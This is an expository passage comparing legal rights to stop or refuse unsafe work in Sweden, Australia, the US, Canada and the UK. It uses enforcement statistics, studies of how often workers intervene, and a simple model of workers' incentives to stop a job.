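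This arrangement only partly solves the problem of several employers. A subcontractor with three workers on a site may have no representative. Unions can appoint regional representatives to cover such workplaces, and they reported about 1,550 representatives for 2022. But LO's *När och mot vem kan RSO ställa arbetsmiljökrav?*, a guide from the main blue-collar union confederation, warns that a regional representative's area of responsibility within a workplace is often limited. The rules on when these representatives can make demands, and of which employers, take a whole booklet to explain, which makes them hard to look up in an emergency.

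### The Australian power to direct others to stop

Australia has a similar written rule but handles disputes differently. Tasmania's act follows a model law that every Australian state and territory except Victoria has adopted. The act lets a trained representative halt work by their own group if they have a reasonable concern that the work would expose group members to a serious risk from an immediate or imminent hazard. The representative must normally consult the business first.

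The act sets no time limit on the stop. Workers must remain available for suitable other work, which the business may assign in the meantime. Either side can ask the regulator to send an inspector to help settle the matter. In Sweden the employer needs a ruling to restart work over the representative's objection, whereas the Australian process relies more on agreement between the two sides.

Australian representatives are not personally liable for what they do in good faith, but they can lose the position if they use their powers for an improper purpose. An employer harmed by such conduct can apply to have them disqualified. This seems sensible, since it leaves honest mistakes unpunished and gives employers a remedy against deliberate misuse.

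The law also partly solves the electrician's problem by allowing several businesses and their workers to agree to form a single work group, with representatives who cover all of them. One representative could then direct both the roofers and the electricians on a building site to stop. But all the businesses involved must negotiate the arrangement, any of them may withdraw, and a subcontractor that will leave the site in three weeks has little reason to take part.

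### How often Swedish representatives stop work

The regulator Arbetsmiljöverket counts the stops that employers ask it to rule on, but it groups construction with manufacturing, trade and some other industries.

| Year | Stops referred to the regulator | Stops in the group that includes construction | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 103 | 28 | 62 |
| 2022 | 103 | 22 | 47 |
| 2023 | 90 | 16 | 39 |
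| 2024 | 76 | 24 | 31 |
| 2025 | 112 | 37 | 51 |

Over the five years, the mixed group had 127 of the 484 stops, or about 26%. Construction had at most that many, and probably far fewer. In 2025, health and social care alone had 36 stops, almost as many as the whole mixed group. The most common reasons for stops that year were threats and violence, and problems with the indoor environment. Swedish representatives therefore use this power in care homes and schools at least as much as on building sites. In 2021, 30 of the 103 cases concerned the coronavirus.

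These numbers are small for a country with about 96,000 safety representatives, roughly one referred stop for every 1,070 of them in 2023. The true number of stops is higher, because the regulator never hears about those where the employer agrees and fixes the problem. That may happen often in construction, where a missing guardrail is easy to see and quick to replace. The count may also be low because temporary workers are afraid to object.

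Representatives more often take the slower route of asking the regulator to intervene while the work continues, which they can do if an employer's response to a hazard does not satisfy them. They did so 469 times in 2025, about four times as often as employers referred a stop. This is roughly what one would expect if representatives treated the stop as a last resort, since most workplace hazards probably do not meet the standard of immediate and serious danger.

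The annual report does not give the share of stops that the regulator upheld, and the figure would be hard to interpret if it did. In many cases the regulator gets the two sides to cooperate and find a solution themselves, so it makes no ruling. In the remaining cases, both sides were stubborn or the danger was hard to judge. A low share upheld among those would not mean that most stops were needless.

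### Job insecurity

When a worker stops a job on a building site and the crew resolves the problem, usually nobody reports the stop to a regulator. The safety manager who could not remember a stop in ten years is only one person, and his firm may not be typical. The evidence on who is willing to become a safety representative is somewhat better, although it covers all industries.

For Arbetsmiljöverket's 2024 report, the polling company Novus held six online focus groups with 54 people from unions and employers' organizations. The union groups said insecure employment discourages people from becoming representatives. Participants from LO's unions, which include the building workers' union, said others can see the role as troublesome, so a person who takes it may feel their job is at risk. They also mentioned fear of falling out with managers and colleagues.

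The employers' groups agreed that potential conflict puts people off. They explained job tenure differently, saying that a worker's commitment to a workplace depends partly on how long they have been there and how long they intend to stay. Both explanations fit construction, but they have different remedies. Stronger protection against reprisal would help workers who fear losing a contract, but it would not persuade those who feel little commitment to a site because they are leaving soon.

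The focus groups have clear limits as evidence. The organizations chose their own participants, who included experts, officials and experienced representatives, rather than a random sample of workers who had turned the role down. The study also asked about taking on the role, which is an easier decision than halting a job. Still, if insecurity discourages people from taking on the role, it very plausibly discourages them from using its most confrontational power.

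The number of local representatives in LO's blue-collar unions also fell by about 15%, from 64,400 in 2012 to 54,500 in 2020, while the number in white-collar and professional unions rose, according to a state inquiry cited in the same report. This matters for construction because the Swedish halt right depends on someone volunteering as a representative, and nobody can use it on a site without one.

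### Employers' complaint of misuse

Employers fear that unions will use safety stops to gain leverage in bargaining. Even a short stop can be very expensive in construction if it comes at the wrong moment, so a union that wants better pay could gain a lot by reporting a hazard on the morning of a concrete pour. A royal commission on Australia's building industry concluded in 2003 that unions there were misusing safety in this way. The unions regarded the commission as a political attack on them, but unions do have the incentive it described.

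Swedish employers made more than 1,000 requests to have stops lifted over several years, according to Aktuellt i Politiken's *Över 1 000 strider om skyddsombudsstopp*. This shows that employers often disagree with representatives, though disagreement is not evidence of bad faith. Svenskt Näringsliv, the main employers' confederation, argues more broadly in *Dags att tänka nytt* that the law should be more flexible about how companies organize safety work, because they differ in size, industry and union membership. It also says that having an employee to discuss safety with is often an important asset.

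The Swedish counts make widespread misuse unlikely. If unions found the power useful in pay disputes, we would expect more than around 100 disputed stops a year across the whole economy. The counts do not rule out serious misuse at a few large sites, where a handful of stops could do a lot of damage.

The timing of stops would be a better test. If representatives were using stops to win other disputes, stops should become more common as pay agreements expire or during expensive phases of a project, without a matching rise in injuries or confirmed hazards. Counting false stops is not enough, because honest representatives make them too.

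## Legal protection for workers who stop or refuse work

Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell did maintenance at a Whirlpool appliance plant in Marion, Ohio. They had no Swedish-style safety representative to halt a job for them. An overhead conveyor at the plant carried parts, and a wire-mesh screen caught any that fell. The screen hung 20 feet above the floor, according to Quimbee's *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall*, a case summary for law students. Workers stood on iron frames to remove the fallen parts and sometimes stepped onto the mesh. Several had fallen partly or completely through, and on June 28, 1974, one fell to his death.

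Whirlpool was replacing the mesh with heavier wire but had not finished. Deemer and Cornwell complained to managers, and Deemer called the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The next night their foreman told them to work on a section of the old mesh. They refused, and he sent them home without pay for the last six hours of the shift. Both later received written reprimands.

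The Secretary of Labor sued Whirlpool, relying on a Labor Department regulation that protects some refusals to work. The district court agreed that the regulation covered the two men but held it invalid. An appeals court reversed. Appeals courts elsewhere had disagreed about the regulation, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor and the Supreme Court* (1981) notes, so the Supreme Court had to settle it.

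In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the regulation. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 doesn't mention a right to refuse work, but the Court reasoned that a right to avoid death or serious injury served the Act's purpose of preventing them.

### The five conditions for a protected refusal

The right is an exception. Employers may ordinarily discipline someone who refuses normal duties over an alleged hazard, according to the text of the regulation, section 1977.12 of Title 29, published by OSHA (2019). Garrahan (2016), in *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)*, a memo from the head of OSHA's whistleblower program, divides the exception into five conditions. A worker must meet all of them:

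1. **A reasonable fear of death or serious injury.** A reasonable person in the worker's position would have to conclude that the danger was real.
2. **Good faith.** The worker must be refusing because of the danger, and not, say, to win an argument about overtime.
3. **No reasonable alternative.** The refusal fails if the worker could have done a different task, or could easily have done the same one more safely.
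4. **Too little time for the normal enforcement channels.** In practice, this means the worker had no reasonable chance to contact OSHA first.
5. **A request to the employer.** Where possible, the worker must have asked for a correction and failed to get one.

OSHA's own investigators have misapplied the fourth condition. Garrahan describes a pipefitter who was welding inside a building when the power failed. He stopped work and eventually left while it was still dark. OSHA dismissed his complaint partly because he had not gone to the authorities, although he could not have known that the lights would go out. In fiscal 2014, about 22% of the cases in the agency's internal review meetings involved a possible misapplication of the refusal test. Difficult cases are probably more likely to reach those meetings, so the error rate across all refusals may be lower.

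The fourth condition also excludes most slow hazards. According to Garrahan's memo, the risk need not be "imminent", but a worker who has known about a danger for weeks has had time to call OSHA. The pipe at the Richmond refinery corroded for years, and an operator who refused to run the unit during that time would probably have failed this condition, even if they were right about the pipe.

The regulation also protects only people who refuse to expose themselves to danger. It does not protect someone in a safe control room who declines to start a process that might poison the neighboring town.

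Contractors' employees at Energy Department sites have an easier test in one respect. Under the rule in FindLaw's *Reasonable fear of serious injury*, they can justify a refusal if they lack the training or skills needed to take part safely. Garrahan's memo describes a laborer whose employer fired him about ten minutes after he refused to drive a forklift that he said he had never learned to use. The laborer had to show that the danger was grave and that ten minutes was too short to call OSHA, while an Energy Department contractor's employee could rely on the missing training.

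A worker who only complains about a hazard does not have to meet the five conditions. Section 11(c) of the 1970 act forbids reprisal for complaints to an employer or to OSHA, as well as for refusals. Garrahan therefore reminds investigators that a worker can still have a good case after an unprotected refusal if the employer was actually punishing an earlier complaint. American law generally protects people who report a danger much better than people who halt the work, and recent laws covering AI lab employees follow the same pattern.

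### What the right leaves out

A protected refusal does not entitle the worker to pay for the idle time, so a worker who is right about the danger can still lose most of a day's income. While drafting the act, Congress considered and rejected a provision for such pay, which critics called "strike with pay". The Supreme Court upheld the regulation partly because it forbids punishment but, unlike the rejected provision, does not require employers to pay wages for the idle time.

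The worker also cannot order the employer to fix the hazard or stop anyone else's work. Whirlpool's foreman could have asked two other people to go up on the mesh, and the regulation did not require him to tell them that Deemer and Cornwell had just refused.

Canada's federal labor code deals with both problems. An employer who gives the refused task to someone else must tell that person about the refusal and the reasons for it. Employees left idle by the stoppage are still paid until work resumes or their shift ends, whichever comes first. These rules reduce the wages lost because of a refusal and make it harder for a manager to bypass one by quietly reassigning the task.

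### Why a US inspector needs a judge

Congress also considered letting the Labor Department shut down all or part of a plant in imminent danger, and rejected that too. It put the power in the courts instead, in section 662 of Title 29 of the US Code. The procedure has several steps:

1. An inspector finds a danger that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious harm immediately, or before the normal enforcement process could remove it.
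2. The inspector tells the employer and the affected employees about the danger, and tells them that he or she is recommending court action.
3. The Secretary of Labor decides whether to petition a federal district court.
4. The judge may order the employer to correct the danger and may bar people from the area. Without notice to the employer, a temporary order can last no more than five days.

The court's order must let people stay if they are needed to remove the danger or to shut down a continuous process safely. Concern for safe shutdown also leads refineries to restrict shutdown authority to trained operators. If the Secretary arbitrarily refuses to go to court, an employee at risk can ask a judge to compel action, but that is of little use against a danger that may kill someone the same day.

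Many employers presumably fix the problem when an inspector points it out, since ignoring a written warning would look terrible after a death. But the inspector then has to rely on cooperation from the very employers least likely to give it.

Other inspectors can act on the spot. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger must order everyone out of the affected area, except those needed to deal with it. A British inspector can serve a prohibition notice that takes effect at once and normally stays in force during an appeal. California, which runs its own workplace safety program, lets its inspectors prohibit the use of a machine or an area that is an imminent hazard. The objection to such powers is that one official's mistake can be very expensive. A quick appeal would reduce that cost without leaving people in danger while they wait for a judge.

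### How the main laws compare

| Law | What triggers protection | Who has it | Deadline to complain | Remedy | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 11(c), US | Refusal that meets the five conditions; also safety complaints | Most private-sector employees | 30 days | Reinstatement and back pay | OSHA investigates; the Labor Department chooses whether to sue in federal court |
| National Labor Relations Act, US | A joint protest or walkout over working conditions | Most private-sector employees, but not supervisors | 6 months | Reinstatement and back pay | National Labor Relations Board |
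| Mine Act, US | Refusal based on a good-faith, reasonable belief in a hazard; also complaints | Miners, their representatives and job applicants | 60 days | Temporary reinstatement during the case, then back pay | An independent review commission |
| Energy Reorganization Act, US | Refusal of a practice that nuclear law forbids, after telling the employer; also reports | Employees of nuclear licensees and their contractors, among others | 180 days | Reinstatement, back pay and damages | OSHA first, then a Labor Department judge; federal court if the case takes over a year |
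| Canada Labour Code | Reasonable cause to believe there is a danger to oneself or, in some cases, a coworker | Employees in federally regulated industries | 90 days | Reinstatement and lost pay | A government official rules on the danger; a labor board rules on reprisal |
| Employment Rights Act 1996, UK | Reasonable belief in serious and imminent danger | Employees; for reprisals short of dismissal, other workers too | 3 months, with an extension to 6 under a 2025 act | Reinstatement or compensation | Employment tribunal |

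The National Labor Relations Act requires the least proof of danger. In January 1959, seven machinists in Baltimore walked out of a bitterly cold shop after its furnace broke down, and their employer fired them. The Supreme Court ruled for them in 1962, holding that they needed only to have acted together over their working conditions, whether or not walking out was reasonable.

This protection also has weaknesses. An employer may be able to permanently replace workers who walk out, unless conditions were abnormally dangerous. A union that has agreed not to strike may have given up the right to walk out over lesser hazards. The act excludes supervisors, who often have the best view of a hazard that affects a whole plant.

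Nuclear workers can refuse work for reasons other than their own safety. If a manager tells an engineer to falsify a weld record, the engineer can point out that this is illegal and decline, even if the weld could never hurt the engineer. The protection covers dangers to the public, but it depends on the worker being able to cite a law or regulation. An engineer who fears a new danger that no rule covers could still be protected for reporting it, but would have a weaker case for refusing the work.

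British law goes further in one way, because it also protects an employee who takes appropriate steps to protect "other persons" from serious and imminent danger. In 1999 an appeal tribunal held that this included members of the public, in a case about a chef who had refused to cook chicken he thought was unfit to eat.

Article 13 of Convention 155 of the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, sets a general standard for national laws to protect workers from "undue consequences" if they leave a situation that they have reasonable justification to believe presents an imminent and serious danger to their life or health. Each country sets the details according to its own conditions and practice. Article 13 does not cover danger to the public. The United States has not ratified the convention.

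### What happens to reprisal complaints

OSHA investigates reprisal complaints under 25 federal statutes, and about 70% of the complaints arise under section 11(c). In fiscal 2025 OSHA received 14,125 complaints and docketed 3,352, meaning it opened formal investigations into them. That is about one for every four received, although many of the others were about matters outside its jurisdiction. OSHA completed 3,245 investigations that year.

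As of May 2026, OSHA's public statistics still ended with fiscal 2023. That year the agency decided 2,688 cases under section 11(c) and found merit in 12 of them, according to OSHA's table of outcomes. Another 675 ended in a settlement. Adding up six years of the agency's figures gives a steadier picture:

| Outcome, fiscal 2018 to 2023 | Section 11(c) | Nuclear workers | Other statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
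| OSHA found merit | 105 (0.8%) | 2 (1.3%) | 96 (1.6%) |
| Settled | 3,443 (26.6%) | 43 (27.0%) | 1,084 (18.4%) |
| Dismissed | 6,966 (53.8%) | 91 (57.2%) | 3,751 (63.7%) |
| Withdrawn | 2,443 (18.9%) | 17 (10.7%) | 637 (10.8%) |
| Worker took the case to court | Not available | 6 (3.8%) | 319 (5.4%) |
| Total | 12,957 | 159 | 5,887 |

These cases cover every kind of reprisal, and few involve a refusal to work. Garrahan counted only 138 section 11(c) complaints that OSHA closed in fiscal 2015 because the law did not protect the refusal.

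Slightly more than a quarter of section 11(c) cases ended in a favorable outcome for the worker, almost always a settlement. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found in 2009 that OSHA's data somewhat overstated such outcomes. Settlements averaged $8,666 in fiscal 2013, according to *Whistleblowers and Job Safety* (Spieler, 2014), testimony by a law professor who chaired the federal advisory committee on whistleblower protection. Only about 12% of settlements from fiscal 2009 to 2013 gave the worker the job back.

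By law, the Labor Department is supposed to notify a section 11(c) complainant of its decision within 90 days, but investigations often take longer. Law360's *Key OSHA Virus Whistleblower Insights From Watchdog Audit* reports that in 2020 the department's inspector general found an average of 279 days to close a case. OSHA has since sent special teams to clear old cases, and in fiscal 2025 the average pending case was 151 days old, down from about six months a year earlier.

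The 151-day average covers only cases that are still open, so workers wait longer than that for an answer. If cases arrived steadily and all took equally long, the average open case would be halfway through, and a complete investigation would take about 300 days. Real cases are surely less uniform, so 300 days is only a rough estimate.

OSHA's whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, according to *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, an analysis by the law firm Conn Maciel Carey. The agency's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would keep 76 people for section 11(c) and move the other statutes, including the nuclear one, to a new Office of Civil Rights. Because 76 is about two-thirds of the 2025 staff and section 11(c) accounts for about 70% of complaints, the change alone would not give investigators more time for each case.

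### Weak claims or weak enforcement?

Suppose 1,000 workers file complaints and 250 get a favorable result. The agency may have recognized all 250 valid claims, or it may have missed half of 500 valid claims. The success rate is 25% either way, so it does not measure how well the law works.

Many claims are likely to be weak. Filing costs nothing and does not require a lawyer, and workers fired for ordinary reasons may believe that a safety complaint was the cause. Employers may also settle the strongest cases before anyone files, or lose them in a union grievance.

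Strong evidence also shows that enforcement is weak, partly because of how the statute is designed. Michaels (2014), then head of OSHA, told senators that the agency rejected more than 200 complaints a year for missing the 30-day deadline. One came from a tanker driver who said his employer fired him after a chemical spilled on him. OSHA counted his complaint as one day late, so it could not investigate.

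Section 11(c) requires a worker to prove that the employer retaliated because of the protected activity, whereas most newer statutes require proof only that the activity contributed to the reprisal. A worker who loses at OSHA can ask the agency to review its own decision but cannot get a hearing before a judge. The worker also cannot sue under section 11(c) if the department's lawyers decline the case. From fiscal 1996 to 2008, the lawyers rejected 279 of the cases that OSHA referred to them and won 8 in court, according to figures that Spieler could not fully verify. Cooperation between OSHA and the lawyers later improved, and the lawyers accepted or settled 52 of 69 cases referred between 2011 and early 2013.

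Audits have found faults in the investigations too. In 2010, about 80% of the investigations reviewed under three statutes lacked at least one essential element, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA Needs to Continue to Strengthen Its Whistleblower Protection Programs* (2015). The 2015 audit found that this share had fallen to 18%, according to Zuckerman Law. But 72% of investigations were still late, by an average of 163 days, according to JD Supra.

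The improvement did not reach everyone. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Region IX Whistleblower Protection Program Complaints Were Not Complete or Timely* (2020) examined OSHA's western region, where investigators had about twice the national average caseload. It found that 96% of the sampled investigations were incomplete and 88% were late, by an average of 634 days. The auditors found no misconduct, so the main problem seems to have been understaffing.

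These audits did not establish how many dismissed workers deserved to win, because an incomplete investigation can still reach the right answer. A better test would have independent reviewers reinvestigate a random sample of dismissed complaints. If they upheld 5%, weak claims would explain most of the dismissals, but if they upheld 40%, OSHA would be failing many workers.

Comparing statutes does not settle whether stronger procedures improve workers' outcomes. Nuclear workers have a longer deadline, an easier burden of proof and a right to a hearing, but their share of favorable outcomes at OSHA was almost the same as under section 11(c). The share was lower under the other statutes, most of which also have stronger procedures than section 11(c). However, Spieler notes that OSHA could screen out section 11(c) complaints before docketing them, which it could not do under nearly all the other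 laws. The section 11(c) cases in the table had therefore already been screened. The table also omits what workers later won before a judge.

The low success rate probably reflects both causes. Many claims may well be weak, but even if most are, the short deadline, the lack of a hearing and the long delays would defeat some good ones.

### Does protection make people more willing to stop?

A worker who loses a job for refusing a task has a legal chance of partial compensation much later. Suppose the worker is unemployed for five months and loses $20,000 in wages. With a 27% chance of a settlement at the 2013 average of $8,666, the expected payment is about $2,300, or 12% of the lost wages. This estimate assumes OSHA dockets the complaint, and it excludes any reinstatement. These odds would give a careful worker little comfort, but most workers probably don't know them and may overestimate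 or underestimate their protection.

Researchers have studied reporting much more than stopping work. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that workers filed more safety complaints with OSHA after states raised unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. This is good evidence that fear of lost income keeps some workers from reporting. It does not show that section 11(c) relieves that fear, because unemployment benefits, unlike section 11(c) remedies, usually arrive within weeks and don't require proof of an employer's motive.

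Evidence from corporate fraud is less encouraging about legal protection alone. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, found no rise in the share of frauds that employees exposed after Congress strengthened their protection in 2002. Employees came forward more often in health care, where they can receive part of the money the government recovers. The study had only a few years of data after the 2002 act, and exposing fraud is quite different from stopping unsafe work. Still, it suggests that employees respond more to a likely reward than to a possible legal remedy for retaliation.

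Protection after the fact is still useful because it gives employers some reason to hesitate and gives a union or company lawyer something to cite when a manager wants to punish someone. But section 11(c) in its present form probably leads few people to stop work who would otherwise have kept going. OSHA acknowledges part of the problem in its budget request, warning that a large backlog could deter workers from identifying hazards.

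The Mine Act's temporary reinstatement seems more likely to change what people do. Unless the complaint is frivolous, the review commission must order the miner reinstated while the case continues. The miner keeps earning a wage, and the employer is the one who wants a quick decision. False claims cost employers more, since they may have to keep paying someone they had good reason to dismiss. When the danger is severe, it is reasonable to accept that expense in exchange for fewer cases where work should have stopped but didn't.

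Even quick reinstatement helps only a worker who has lost something definite and can show why. If the main contractor doesn't call a roofer for the next job, the roofer would find it very hard to prove that stopping work two months earlier was the reason.

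## How often the authority is used, and why workers hold back

In a 2010 survey, 97% of respondents said their company had a policy that let them stop work when they saw something unsafe, but they said they intervened in only 39% of the unsafe acts they saw. A researcher who spent three months with an Australian water utility, however, found that its crews stopped jobs constantly and considered it routine. Both findings can be true because the two studies counted very different things as a stop.

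### The RAD Group survey

A Texas consulting firm, the RAD Group, ran the survey online in 14 countries and ten languages. More than 2,600 people answered, from laborers to chief operating officers, and two-thirds of them worked in oil and gas services. *Study* (Ragain, Ragain and colleagues, 2011) reports that respondents saw an average of three unsafe acts a week and intervened in 1.2 of them. Intervening meant dealing directly with the person, so filling in an observation card did not count.

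Respondents said 79% of interventions changed the behavior immediately and 48% changed it permanently. The consultants calculated that workers immediately stopped about a third of the unsafe acts they saw.

Workers intervened more often, in 62% of cases, when they also documented the act for a company observation program. Filling in a card may have prompted them to speak up, but it is just as likely that they filled it in after dealing with the problem. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that observation programs work.

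When asked why they usually kept quiet, about 25% of respondents said the other person would become defensive or angry, and about 20% said speaking up would make no difference. EHS Today's *A Study of Safety Intervention* (2011), a longer article by the same consultants, stresses that respondents did not say their supervisors discouraged them from stopping work. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority*, which includes information from an interview with a director of the consultants' firm, reports that workers feared retribution. The consultants' own articles give more support to the first account. But the two main reasons cover only about 45% of respondents, and neither of the consultants' articles lists the others' reasons, so some of them may well have feared punishment.

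The magazine also writes that more than 60% of the workers would not speak up, which confuses the share of unsafe acts with the share of workers. The survey would give roughly the same result if every worker spoke up, but only in two of every five unsafe acts.

Respondents judged their colleagues much more harshly than themselves. When colleagues acted unsafely, 82% of respondents thought the usual reason was that those colleagues didn't want to make the extra effort. Only 8% gave that reason for their own unsafe acts, and 59% said they usually hadn't realized the act was unsafe. A worker who treats a colleague as lazy is likely to get an angry reply and will be less inclined to speak up again.

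The 39% figure comes from people's memories of an ordinary week, and most people remember themselves as a little braver than they were. It also covers all unsafe acts, so it doesn't show how often workers stay silent about something that could kill someone. The consultants also have a commercial interest in a low number. The RAD Group promotes its intervention training with the claim that untrained employees intervene in fewer than 40% of cases. The figure may be right, but it is a rough estimate from one survey.

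### Focus groups in the gas industry

For *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) held ten focus groups with workers in various roles in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. They concluded that stopping work depends on procedures, technical conditions and the people nearby, as well as on an individual's willingness to do it.

Workers hesitated if they feared how others would react, disagreed with colleagues about the risk, or thought they lacked credibility. Experience and job security also affected their willingness to stop work. A written stop-work policy helped because workers could point to it as their reason for stopping, which made the objection less personal. Support from managers and teammates also helped.

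Focus groups are good for learning what people worry about, but they don't measure how often people stop work. People asked about stopping work for safety will also tend to recall the tense and memorable occasions. David Provan, one of the researchers, later acknowledged this kind of limit in *How are stop work decisions made?*, an episode of the podcast The Safety of Work, when he noted that his team had never observed anyone making the decision.

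### Three months with a water utility

For *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021), Havinga rode along with six repair crews, ten operators in all, as they fixed burst mains and leaking pipes. He had come to study the company's safety procedures and became interested in stopping work only after he heard two new employees discuss when to hand a job over.

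The researchers counted a stop-work decision whenever a crew decided not to finish a job at the assigned time with its normal members, or considered doing so. By this definition, operators working alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs. Two-person crews did it less often, but still more than once a week on average. Usually they just called the dispatchers, explained what the job needed, and moved on to the next one.

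Their reasons were mostly practical:

- Another crew had better tools for the job.
- The job needed more people.
- It would take longer than the rest of the shift.
- It would cut off many customers' water at dinner time.
- It was beside a railway line, and nobody had arranged for the required railway observer.

Some of these handovers clearly made the work safer, since a tired operator with the wrong tools is more likely to get hurt. But the crews saw them as decisions about how best to finish the job. Workers didn't have to prove that anything was dangerous, and colleagues didn't question them.

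Written rules had little direct effect. Crews had to complete a checklist before certain hazardous activities, and if they could not meet a requirement, they were supposed to stop unless they got special permission. All but one of the crews said that at least one item on that day's lists was impossible. They ticked it, crossed it out or left it blank, and carried on, because the next crew would face the same conditions. Havinga saw only one job stop over a checklist requirement, the one beside the railway, and that operator knew the rule without opening the list. The job lacked an observer, a problem that someone could fix before the next crew arrived, unlike the impossible items.

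Crews were more reluctant to stop when a customer had no water, when they would have to leave an open hole in the street, or when no replacement crew was free. These are sensible concerns, but they mean crews felt the most pressure to continue when the job was urgent.

This is a small study of one department in one company, and a leaking pipe is less dangerous than a leaking refinery. The crews could stop easily because someone else would do the job the next day. A drilling crew that sees pressure rising in a well cannot leave it for another team.

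### What each study counts as a stop

The same worker can look very ready to stop work in one study and very reluctant in another, because the studies count different things. Suppose an operator has ten jobs in a week and hands over four of them, two because the shift is ending and two because another crew has a bigger excavator. The operator also sees a colleague working without eye protection and says nothing. Havinga and colleagues would count four stops in ten jobs, while the RAD Group would count one unsafe act and no intervention.

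| Study | Method | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ragain and colleagues | Online survey of more than 2,600 people | Direct interventions in unsafe acts that the worker noticed | 39% of such acts |
| Weber and colleagues | Ten focus groups | Stops for safety, as workers described them | No rate; willingness alone is not enough |
| Havinga and colleagues | Three months of observation | Jobs a crew did not finish as assigned, or considered not finishing | Lone operators handed over all or part of almost half their jobs |

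The definitions explain part of the disagreement, but the situations also differ. Telling a colleague to stop implies that he is doing something wrong, while handing over your own job accuses no one. Havinga accepted on The Safety of Work that difficult stop-work decisions probably exist too, but he argued that companies can make many of them easy by organizing the work differently, for example by giving crews another way to get the job done.

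That seems right for routine hazards. It also plausibly explains the high pull rates on Toyota's lines, where pulling the andon cord is just a way to ask for help. It would help much less with a decision like the one at Chevron's Richmond refinery, because no other crew could have taken over the leaking pipe while the plant kept running.

### How common is fear of reprisal?

Surveys by trade unions suggest that many offshore workers are afraid to speak up. Australian Unions' *Beneath the surface* (2026) reports on an early 2025 survey of 501 union members in offshore oil and gas. A quarter said managers pressured workers not to raise safety issues, compared with 16% in a broader survey of Australian workers. The report gives this gap as "approximately 19%", but the difference is 9 percentage points, a relative increase of about 56%.

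Of the 210 injured respondents, 18% (about 38 people) had needed time off but hadn't taken it. When asked why, 72% of that group said they feared for their jobs. The report describes this result as 72% of offshore workers worrying that raising safety issues could harm their job security. The result is concerning, but it doesn't measure fear of stopping work.

In Britain, 38.5% of more than 700 offshore workers surveyed by the union Unite felt unable to report an incident because they feared victimization, according to Offshore Energy's *Offshore workers see decline in oil & gas safety standards*. The campaign group Platform (2023) heard in workshops that employers had marked contractors who raised concerns as "Not Required Back". A contractor who isn't called for the next job would find it hard to prove that this was a reprisal.

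These percentages are probably too high for the whole workforce, because people with a grievance are more likely to answer a union's survey about safety. Results from Norway's offshore regulator are more positive. Its 2025 survey received 6,349 responses, covering about 26% of estimated working hours (Havtil, 2026). Workers gave better ratings than in 2023 on 14 of 39 statements about health, safety and the environment, and a worse rating on only one. But this survey was also voluntary, and some workers could still be afraid to halt a costly job even if the general climate has improved.

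Workers seem to find it much easier to stop their own dangerous task than to oppose someone powerful. In the Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Results of the survey on maritime safety*, Norwegian seafarers gave an average of more than 4 out of 5 to the statement that they stop their work if it might be dangerous to themselves or others. These answers are self-reported, and such a statement is easy to agree with. The Company of Master Mariners of Australia's *Half of OSV crews would rather compromise safety than say no* describes a small study of 50 people from offshore shipping companies. All of them would warn someone who was doing something life-threatening, but about half would sooner compromise safety than say no to a client.

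Studies of workers with little security point the same way:

- In *Young workers’ perceptions about occupational carcinogens* (2025), about 62% of young workers felt comfortable enough to refuse unsafe work.
- Immigrant workers in Canada knew about their right to refuse but seldom used it, because they feared losing hours or their jobs, according to *Highly Educated Immigrant Workers’ Perspectives of Occupational Health and Safety* (2022).
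- *Silica Hazards in Engineered Stone Countertop Production* (2025) draws on interviews with 20 workers in Los Angeles. One was afraid to ask for better protection because he had seen the company fire a coworker who asked for masks.
- Of 371 small-scale gold miners in Ghana, only 45, or 12%, had ever refused work over safety, according to *Injury Profiles Associated with Artisanal and Small-Scale Gold Mining in Tarkwa, Ghana* (2015). Their reasons included cracked floors and weakened tunnel roofs.

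These groups differ too much to combine their numbers. They are most useful for showing that workers can know about a right without feeling able to use it. *Considering Work Arrangement as an “Exposure” in Occupational Health Research and Practice* (2020) makes the same point about temporary and contract workers, who may accept dangerous tasks to stay in an employer's favor.

### Why a worker stops less often than the employer should want

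Even when no manager is vindictive, a worker stands to gain less from a correct stop than the company does, as at Richmond. A simple model shows how large the difference can be.

The company's threshold is the one given earlier, written more simply. If *p* is the chance that the danger is real, *C* the cost of stopping and *L* the loss that a timely stop avoids, the company gains when *p* is greater than *C* / *L*. (*L* is *C* + *H* in the earlier formula.)

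The worker does not bear *C* or save *L*. Let *c* be the harm to the worker from a false stop, such as embarrassment, an annoyed supervisor or a lost contract, and let *b* be the benefit to the worker from a correct one, such as thanks, pride or safety. The worker gets *b* with probability *p* and bears *c* with probability 1 − *p*. Stopping is worthwhile for the worker when *p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, which simplifies to *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

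Suppose a stop costs $1 million, an accident costs $500 million, and the worker's *b* and *c* are equal. The company should want a stop whenever the chance of real danger is above 0.2%, but the worker gains from stopping only if that chance is above 50%.

At risk levels in between, the company wants the job to stop, but the worker has a reason to stay silent. If the chance of disaster is 5%, stopping costs the company $1 million and avoids an average loss of $25 million, but the worker who stops the job has a 95% chance of looking foolish.

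Workers have less reason to speak up if people may ignore the warning. Suppose a justified stop succeeds only with probability *q*, and the worker loses *c* if it fails. The threshold then rises to *c* / (*q* × (*b* + *c*)). If *q* is 79%, the share of interventions that worked immediately in the RAD survey, the threshold rises from 50% to about 63%. If *q* is 50%, the worker would have to be certain of the danger just to break even. This fits the reason given by the fifth of respondents who kept quiet because speaking up would make no difference.

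The model also helps explain why people are more willing to stop their own dangerous task. If a worker's own life is at risk, *b* is very large. If *b* is 999 times *c*, the threshold is 0.1%, which is lower than the company's. An engineer who sees a hazard in a data file and would be at home when the accident happened has no such incentive.

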